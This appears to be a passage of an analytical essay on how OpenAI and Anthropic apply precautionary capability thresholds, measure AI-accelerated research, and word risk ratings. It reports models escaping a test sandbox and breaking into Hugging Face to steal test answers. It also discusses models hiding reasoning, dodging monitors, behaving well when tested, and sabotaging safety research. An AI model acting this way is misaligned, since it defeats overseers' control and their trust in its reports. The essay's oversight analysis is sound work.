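Precautionary ratings can also mislead the public. The same High label covers a model barely at the threshold and one far past it, and readers take the label as a finding that the model has the capability. When ChatGPT agent came out, Fortune (2025) told readers the rating meant that the model could give novices meaningful help, which OpenAI had said it could not establish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also blurred the distinction between a precaution and a finding when he wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High in cybersecurity. Fortune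 (2026) reported his post alongside the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence.

A company that permanently acts as if a model had crossed a threshold also loses a reason to find out whether it has. Once the safeguards are running, a trial costs money and could at best allow the company to remove them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that, by July 2025, only Anthropic among seven major developers had run a trial that measured how much a model helps people with such tasks.

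Defenders of the rule have good answers to some of these objections. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological dangers, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and called it a model for others. Developers who wait for proof may not get it until an attack happens. The safeguards are also reversible in principle. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, whereas nobody can take back help that a model has already given. Amodei defended the false alarms as necessary if the safeguards were to miss very few dangerous requests. He called the harm to biomedical research "very painful" and said that Anthropic intended to keep accepting it.

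Outsiders can also learn something from the High label. Before 2025, developers mainly argued that their models could not do serious harm. A company that treats a model as High no longer makes that argument and relies on its safeguards instead, so outsiders know to examine the safeguards. They would learn more if the company also published how close to the threshold it thought the model was and what result would change its mind.

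### Whether developers applied it evenly

A strict application of "cannot rule out" would have put Claude Sonnet 4 under the stricter safeguards as well. It scored above 50 percent on both virology tasks, which was too high for Anthropic to consider the capability ruled out and called for more evaluation. Anthropic cleared the model anyway, noting that it scored below 80 percent, the level at which the tasks would rule the capability in. The company had other evidence in the model's favour, including its much lower score in the planning trial and the opinion of Deloitte's specialists. But the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, and Anthropic had not finished its follow-up analysis. By the end of 2025, the model's successor, Sonnet 4.5, was running under the stricter safeguards.

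When a model is High in hacking, OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards against it deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had not applied these safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it required the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown it could do. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute tests and staff judgement.

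OpenAI treated a lack of proof as a reason to apply safeguards against hacking, but as a reason not to apply them for long-range autonomy in the same model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule autonomy out, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing long tasks alone. OpenAI may be reading its framework as intended, but that reading leaves the burden of proof on whoever suspects the danger.

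In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a closed test environment, then broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), several safety advocates said this looked like the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer when asked whether the models were Critical, and said it was conducting a review with outside advisers. The founder of the Midas Project thought the models were Critical on a plain reading of the definition, but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute, because it mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones the models used might not have qualified.

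That dispute would matter if OpenAI had to prove that the models were Critical. But the rule it had followed at the High level in biology and hacking required only that it could not rule this out, and the break-in made it hard to rule out. The company did not say until August that it could not rule out Critical for its model Astra.

### Cheap safeguards and expensive ones

In the cases where developers acted on doubt alone, the response was feasible for them. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that its classifiers would only moderately increase the computing cost of running the model, and it wrote in February 2026 that it had put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs". It doubted that this would hold at higher levels, citing a RAND security standard meant to withstand the most capable state hackers, which RAND had described as currently impossible to meet. Anthropic rewrote its policy before any model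 reached those levels, and dropped its promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

Asking for more evidence before taking more burdensome steps is defensible. In the release decision, holding the model back was worthwhile only at a far higher probability of danger than adding safeguards was. But the higher thresholds concern worse disasters, and a larger potential loss means that holding back is justified at a lower probability. OpenAI also promised in its framework to halt at Critical, with no exception for how burdensome that would be.

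Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, included a promise that would have exposed this problem earlier: the company would define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having defined ASL-4 in the way it had described, and announced at the same time that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* asked how the company could keep such promises if it could revise them so quietly.

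Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, because a revision in October 2024 had changed the levels to refer to sets of safeguards. It later added that its current policy stated capability thresholds for ASL-4. The critic accepted this but noted that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model getting close to a threshold. Anthropic said changes to the policy needed the approval of its board, in consultation with a trust set up to oversee the company. The relevant change appeared in a marked-up copy on its website, but not in the main summary of revisions.

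Anthropic had a reasonable case for ruling out ASL-4 for Opus 4. Its threshold was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and Opus 4 did about as well as the previous model on its tests, although Anthropic called its analysis of such threats preliminary. But it had no full description of the safeguards that a model past the threshold would need, which are the expensive part. If Anthropic had kept the 2023 promise, it would have had to write them down by May 2025, nine months before it told the public that it might be unable to implement them alone.

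## A threshold that is hard to measure: AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's weapons thresholds concern what a model could help an outsider do, and another of its thresholds concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Faster research harms nobody directly, but it could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has tested for them or built safeguards. The trial with 153 novices took a year or more to set up and run. If AI progress doubled in speed, the newest models would gain at least two years' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

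The speed-up could also compound, because a better model can do more of the work on its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a November 2026 podcast episode, Rodriguez points out that each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts helping to build the next one. Anthropic also warned investors in a securities filing that AI might speed up its model development faster than it can develop, test and introduce safety measures, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

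### Changing definitions

In March 2025 Anthropic set two thresholds. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which is roughly the growth in training compute, counting better algorithms as extra compute. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

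Tests of replacement and tests of pace can give opposite results for the same model. A model that could do a junior researcher's whole job would reach AI R&D-4 even if the company's progress hardly sped up because it depended mainly on computing power. A model that needed supervision on every task could double the pace without replacing anybody if it let senior researchers try ten ideas instead of one. Anthropic's staff have since described their own work in terms much closer to the second case.

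Readers noticed that the February wording was ambiguous. It could mean that AI doubled the rate at which models' abilities improve, or that it doubled researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified that it meant models' abilities. The company said this did not significantly change the policy, but researchers' productivity could double long before the pace of progress did. If AI makes people *f* times as fast at a share *s* of the work, and the rest takes as long as before, then

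overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*f*)

Suppose AI can help with 55 percent of the work on a project, and the rest is waiting for experiments that run no faster. If people work twice as fast on the 55 percent, the project goes only 1.4 times as fast. For the project to go twice as fast, they would have to work 11 times as fast on the 55 percent.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. If it had, the policy would have required the company to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic said the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

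Anthropic therefore also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. METR reviewed an unredacted version and thought it generally presented the evidence clearly. In an approach similar to its rule for biology, Anthropic provided much of what its policy would have required if the model had reached the threshold, while maintaining that the model had not.

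Anthropic also published a general risk report in February, which argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of staff about their use of the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, offered answers that were too coarse, and framed its questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More broadly, METR criticized the argument for focusing on full automation, because AI could speed up research a good deal, and so add to the danger, well before it automated the work.

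METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests of Opus 4.6 had since indicated that the model could not do research independently in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. This is reasonable evidence about a model that people have used for three months, but a company cannot have such evidence when it decides whether to release a model. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that its findings did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

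### What staff can report about their own speed

METR had another reason to distrust the survey. Its earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a separate survey METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated on average that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier research. A first look at respondents' public work suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

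Anthropic's staff surveys have the same problem. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety research group Redwood Research asked what question Anthropic had put to its employees and how long they had spent answering. It also wanted the company to say whether it believed the result, and it wanted senior people such as Jared Kaplan to give their own estimates.

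Counting output avoids relying on memory, but it requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Even if he is right, his figure measures researchers' productivity, and Anthropic had said in April that this was not what the threshold meant.

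### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", so it had not reached the threshold. It invited METR to investigate. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithms, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests for data and excluded some particularly sensitive topics from the interviews.

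METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

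Drawing on all the evidence, METR also judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with the estimate, though considerable disagreement remained. The index could exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and messier work may not have sped up as much. It could also understate progress, since it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

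METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began. That fits Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

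Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did not yet make major contributions by itself, but they reported early signs that it soon might. In informal polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In the invented example above, a twelvefold gain on 55 percent of the work would only about double the overall pace.

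The philosopher Toby Ord has published the most serious challenge to METR's figure. Anthropic used a much larger training run for Mythos than for its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argues that if the analysis allows for this jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez considers this a fair point about the scores, but quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR's other reasons are mostly in passages the public cannot read.

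### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate.

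Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. The argument has some force, because a description of what makes AI research faster also shows others how to speed up theirs. But it would apply to almost any good evidence about this threshold, so a company could always use it to justify keeping that evidence secret, including when the evidence was embarrassing.

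Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

### Whether Anthropic had reached the threshold

Anthropic said in a filing on 2 November that it might soon reach the threshold but had not identified any current model that had reached it. METR published its findings three days later. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that Anthropic treated the threshold as met in an updated filing on 10 November. Anthropic based this on the current pace and what it expected from its next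 models, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

METR's estimate of 1.9 cannot decide between Cotra's reading and Anthropic's first filing. If the confidence interval is read as a spread of probability around 1.9, there is roughly a 40 percent chance that the true ratio is above 2. The answer also depends on what the threshold requires:

| What the threshold requires | Evidence in early November 2026 | Reached? |
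|---|---|---|
| Researchers are twice as productive (the meaning Anthropic ruled out in April) | Polls averaging about 12 times | Yes, if the polls are even roughly right |
| Models improve twice as fast, for any reason | 1.9 times as fast (1.5 to 2.8) | Too close to call |
| Models improve twice as fast because of AI | About 1.7 times as fast, if AI caused 80 percent of the increase | Probably not |
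| The company observes or expects a doubling | Anthropic's expectations for its next models | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| Nobody can rule out a doubling | An interval that extends to 2.8 | Yes |

The figure of 1.7 comes from adding 80 percent of the 0.9 increase to 1. Anthropic's April clarification concerned AI doubling the rate of progress, which suggests that AI has to be the cause. On that reading, METR's central estimates would put the company below the threshold, unless expected progress also counts.

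Estimates of the speedup also depend on the baseline period. Anthropic's February wording compared progress with the period from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared it with March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent increase look larger than it is.

### Who decides

Under its policy, Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies McCandlish, who defended the redactions, as the company's responsible scaling officer. Anthropic has reasons to lean either way. Declaring the threshold met brings expensive duties, including close monitoring of its own AI development and security meant to stop the best-resourced hackers. But investors may like to hear that AI is speeding up its research. In *Anthropic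 Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's October prospectus as putting AI that builds better AI at the core of its business plan.

Outsiders have gained some influence over the process. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers the company chooses. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. In a second review, also published on 5 November, METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", Scripps News reported. But reviewers can only criticise Anthropic's judgement, and Anthropic can remove the evidence behind their criticism.

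Giving the decision to METR would remove the conflict of interest but not the disagreement, because METR's own staff disagreed about the same data. Anthropic could settle some of the disputed questions without data by saying in advance which index and baseline it will use, whether AI has to be the cause, and how confident it has to be that the threshold has been met. If it had already done so, METR could have reported how likely it was that the company had met a fixed definition, and Ord could have disputed that estimate without also arguing about the definition.

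The level of confidence required of Anthropic would have mattered most in August. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures. That is "less than a factor of 2", as Anthropic had written, but it was not enough to rule out a doubling. Under the rule Anthropic applied to biological weapons in 2025, it would have had to treat the threshold as reached about three months before it told investors that it had reached it.

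## Risk levels stated in words

Anthropic's August 2026 statement that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" came from a risk report. Developers publish these reports periodically to explain how much catastrophic risk they think their models pose, and why. Unlike a system card, a risk report covers all the models the company runs, including those only its staff use, as well as its safeguards and security. For each threat, Anthropic explains how a catastrophe could happen, what its models can do and how it tries to prevent harm. It then rates the remaining risk in a few words.

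The first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February and rated four threats. The second appeared on 14 August.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model misusing its access inside an organisation | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
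| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts two ratings that rose and describes automated research as staying at "low", although Anthropic had rated it "very low" in February. Either way, all four threats now have the same rating.

Aircraft makers can state a failure rate per flight hour because they have tested parts until they broke and counted failures over many years of flying. AI developers have no such count for catastrophes. In August, Anthropic wrote about automated research that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". When people cannot agree on a number, they can often still agree on a word to describe the risk.

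In February, Anthropic applied each rating to both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose. Absolute risk is the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The two can differ greatly when a competitor already sells an equally capable model with no safeguards. For misuse of access and for novel weapons, the company described the two risks in the same words.

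### What readers take "low" to mean

No leading developer appears to have published a scale that assigns numbers to ratings such as "low" or "medium". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" in the August report, so he called its conclusion "kind of vibey".

Anthropic came closest to a definition in February, when it described two situations. If models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything they did, it would consider serious misuse of their access "very unlikely". If models routinely did major technical work with little oversight, as senior employees do, it would consider such misuse "highly plausible". By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's own products, which moved the company some way from the first situation towards the second. But Anthropic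 had not described any situation in between, so readers cannot tell how far the rating should have moved.

Anthropic gave figures in August for the risk from novel weapons. Mowshowitz reports that it put the chance that a given group seriously attempts to make one at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape at 5 to 20 percent per decade. For a single group, these multiply to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. The overall estimates that Anthropic cited ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times as high at each end, as they would be for ten such groups. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and the whole range is rated "low". Mowshowitz would put the risk higher than 1 in 50 even without AI.

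The classic account of how people read such words is Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, and his colleagues had told the American government that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked him what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

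Readers can greatly overestimate small risks described in words. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines* (2004), Knapp, Raynor and Berry told people taking statins about a side effect that occurs in 0.04 percent of patients, a frequency that European guidance calls "rare". People who saw only the word put their chance at 18 percent on average, 450 times the actual rate, while people who saw the figure put it at 2.1 percent.

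The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a scale in which "very unlikely" means a probability below 10 percent. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the scale on readers in 24 countries in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, but came closer to the intended meaning when the range was printed next to the phrase. An AI developer would therefore communicate risk more clearly by printing the range beside every rating than by defining its scale only in an appendix. It would also need to divide low probabilities much more finely than the panel does, since 9 percent would be a very high probability for a catastrophe.

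### How the August argument works

The most elaborate argument in the August report is about misaligned behaviour. Anthropic counts a model's computation as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's published principles for the model. Honest mistakes do not count. The danger is that a model with wide access inside a company or government could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later disaster more likely.

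The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model called Model 2, which, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported, the company uses heavily but does not plan to release. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that its safeguards do not prevent. It divides this into three parts:

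- known misalignment, which it has reason to think its models have;
- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations;
- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular circumstances, so that tests could miss it.

It then splits each part into three factors:

expected harm = P(it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of that harm not prevented)

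| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since people have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (one rating for probability and harm together) | | Low |

Mowshowitz calls both steps accounting identities. Any misalignment is either known or unknown, and any unknown misalignment is either pervasive or not, so the three parts must add up to the whole. The factors must multiply to the expected harm because the third is defined to make them do so. Both identities hold however dangerous the models are, so all the evidence has to come from the ratings in the table, which are judgements.

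The third factor is the share of the harm that gets through, which can differ greatly from the share of incidents that get through. Suppose that 99 of every 100 incidents would each do 1 unit of harm and the other would do 99 units. A company that catches the 99 smaller incidents and misses the large one stops 99 percent of incidents but only half of the harm.

The second factor depends on another unknown probability, the existing chance of a global catastrophe. In February, Anthropic explained that none of the eight pathways it studied would kill anyone directly. But a model might do poor work on safety research, hide a weakness in code for a later model to exploit, or copy itself to an outside computer, and any of these could lead to a catastrophe later. Anthropic therefore measured the harm by how much the model would raise the chance of a global catastrophe, and gave a proportional increase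 of 50 percent as an example. That increase would add 1 percentage point if the existing chance is 2 percent, and 10 points if it is 20 percent.

People can also accept every rating in a row and still disagree about the result. In the row for unknown pervasive misalignment, one reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 10,000 and "somewhat low" to mean 10 percent, and multiply them to get 1 in 100,000, before multiplying by the harm. Another might take them to mean 1 in 100 and 40 percent and get 1 in 250, which is 400 times as high.

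Mowshowitz also disputes the rating "somewhat low". He argues that if a model were misaligned across the board without Anthropic knowing, the company's monitoring would already have failed, and he doubts that the same monitoring would prevent much of the harm. Anthropic makes no confident claim on this point and relies mainly on the first factor, that this kind of misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

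### The premise that models cannot hide it

Anthropic reasons that serious misalignment is unlikely partly because it has not seen any, including in earlier Claude models that it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave broadly, the misbehavior was easy to spot. A model trying to do serious damage would probably need many attempts, so the company would probably notice at least one and step in.

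Each of these arguments depends on misbehaviour leaving signs. Anthropic therefore first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's monitoring. Its evidence comes from tests in which the models were bad at working through problems without writing down the steps, keeping incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only when they were unlikely to be caught.

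An invented example shows how much depends on whether a model can hide misalignment. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has serious pervasive misalignment. If it does, the company would see nothing suspicious 5 percent of the time if the model could not hide it, and 90 percent of the time if it could. The company then sees nothing suspicious.

| Assumption | Probability of misalignment after a clean record |
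|---|---|
| The model cannot hide it | 0.26% |
| There is a 10% chance that it can | 0.7% |
| The model can hide it | 4.5% |

If the model can hide its misalignment, its clean record is almost worthless as evidence that it is aligned. Even a 10 percent chance that it can nearly triples the probability of misalignment, and two thirds of that probability then comes from the case in which the model is able to hide it.

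If a model could hide its behaviour, several ratings would be wrong at once. The model would be more likely to have undiscovered misalignment, which raises the first factor, and less likely to be stopped, which raises the third. The argument that a company would notice repeated attempts would also be weaker. If the company had a 10 percent chance of noticing each attempt, and the chances were independent, it would notice at least one of 30 attempts about 96 percent of the time. But a model that could tell when nobody was watching would choose those moments, and the company would be no more likely to notice one of 30 attempts than to notice a single attempt.

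Anthropic acknowledges that its first claim may be wrong, and that many of its other claims would then fail too. The tests behind the first claim share a weakness with all tests of behaviour, since a model that could hide things might also hide that ability. Mowshowitz has doubts about the evidence but thinks the claim is probably true for now, and expects it to become less true as models improve.

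### METR's reviews

METR had raised doubts about this premise before the August report. Anthropic's first report on the subject, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run published in October 2025. It covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of the team said they had written a couple of pages on each of nine pathways, arguing that each one's risk was low. Even if every argument is right, the total may not be low, since nine independent risks of 1 percent give a combined risk of almost 9 percent.

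METR saw an unredacted draft, obtained further evidence from Anthropic and agreed that the risk was low. It did not write "very low", and because neither term was defined, readers can't tell whether it disagreed. It thought the evidence was clear and reasonably complete, and the redactions justified. Its main objection was to the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the claim was imprecise about which tasks it covered and did not apply to simple reasoning, such as noticing that a situation is a test. In theory, Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and what was known about earlier models, so it lowered its confidence only slightly.

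Anthropic hoped its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 would let it avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what the model could do, but judging how much risk a model poses is at least as subjective.

METR reviewed two versions of that report. This time it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about how much Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests how the model tends to behave, could detect. Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and the assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour that METR knew of, so it might have missed more. METR recommended that Anthropic investigate both possibilities further.

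METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of what it could do. Because so many people used the model, those weeks are good evidence about anything it does often, but weak evidence about rare events. Four weeks without a major incident would rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, only a rate higher than about one every nine days. Those weeks are even weaker evidence about the pathways Anthropic had in mind, in which a model does something now that matters much later. A hidden weakness in a company's code, for example, would cause no incident until a person or a later model exploited it.

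### Why the rating rose

In April 2026 Anthropic reported an increase in risk without changing its rating, describing the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The system card for its successor, Mythos 5, initially gave the risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, then raised the rating to "low" seven weeks later.

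The main prompt was a series of disclosures about AI models in cybersecurity tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Anthropic reviewed its own past tests and found that its models had been given unintended internet access. Mowshowitz puts the number of such cases at 141,006, including three in which a model broke into real websites. He asks how a company that had missed this could be sure of noticing something worse. When Anthropic published the August report, it had also not yet reviewed the records of an incident involving Mythos 5 in tests by the AI Security Institute.

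Anthropic wrote that it had raised the rating because it was more uncertain, and that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company did not present these incidents as proof that its models had become dangerous, but it said it was less sure than before that severe misalignment would be easy to spot.

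Raising a rating because of uncertainty is reasonable if the rating stands for expected harm. Suppose a company argues that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is badly wrong, in which case the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 9,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If an incident leads the company to double its estimate of the chance of error, the overall chance nearly doubles, even though the argument has not changed.

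Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic could have justified rating the total risk "very low". It had rated one component, the risk that somebody deliberately engineers a misaligned model, as "low", and a sum of risks cannot be smaller than any of its parts. He leans towards "medium", partly because he does not accept that a good case against the eight listed pathways also covers unlisted ones. Anthropic had prepared for those eight, so its success against them is a poor guide to how it would handle a pathway it had not thought of.

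Anthropic's staff did not agree on the rating either. The company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and had it check the draft. The model's review, which Anthropic published, described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The review also criticised Anthropic for removing every detail of an incident that it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. The final rating does not show how far apart the two sides were.

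### The gap in the biology safeguards

A different kind of failure changed the rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Until April 2026, the biology classifiers Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 did not run on the platforms where contractors talked to its models to provide training feedback. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and exchanged around 133 million messages with the models. The conversations also bypassed the company's usual review, so nobody noticed the missing classifiers for eleven months.

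When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another Claude model search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from authorised attempts to find weaknesses, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62, along with 30 from the authorised attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had added to the real risk, but the discovery led it to believe there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

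In a separate incident that became known in April, a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran without the biology classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic ended the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

The February report had not considered the contractors' platforms, so Anthropic later changed the report's rating from "very low" to "low". The models were the same, but Anthropic's estimate of how likely its safeguards were to fail had risen. The correction was candid, and few companies publish one. But if the rating had been a probability, readers could have seen whether the correction doubled the estimate or multiplied it by a hundred.

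### Words or numbers

The best argument for stating risk in words is that a number would look more reliable than it is. A newspaper that reported a 0.01 percent risk would probably leave out the guesses behind it. A rating such as "low, with substantial uncertainty" at least makes the imprecision clear, and anyone who wants to know more has to read the reasoning behind it.

A numerical range can also warn readers that an estimate is uncertain. Anthropic's figures for novel weapons, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, look like rough guesses, but they were specific enough for Mowshowitz to dispute. He could object to the estimated 5 to 20 percent chance that somebody would use a finished weapon. If Anthropic had only called the chance "low", he would have had to ask what that meant before saying whether it was too low.

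Risk levels stated in words are also hard to add up or compare. There is no rule for combining eight "low" risks into a total. Another company's "low" might mean a risk a hundred times as large as Anthropic's, and Anthropic's own usage varies. In the summary of its February report, the company called the risks "low" for all four threats, although it had rated three of them "very low".

A single catastrophe would not refute a risk estimate of "very low" or "1 in 1,000", and waiting for enough catastrophes to check either estimate would be unacceptable. Developers can test narrower claims, though. In February, Anthropic estimated that if Opus 4.6 deliberately did poor work on safety research, it would be unlikely to make any one experiment take more than four times as long. Researchers could test that by having a model do poor work on purpose and timing the experiments. To get some idea of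 how many gaps in safeguards remain, they could also count how many each new report discloses.

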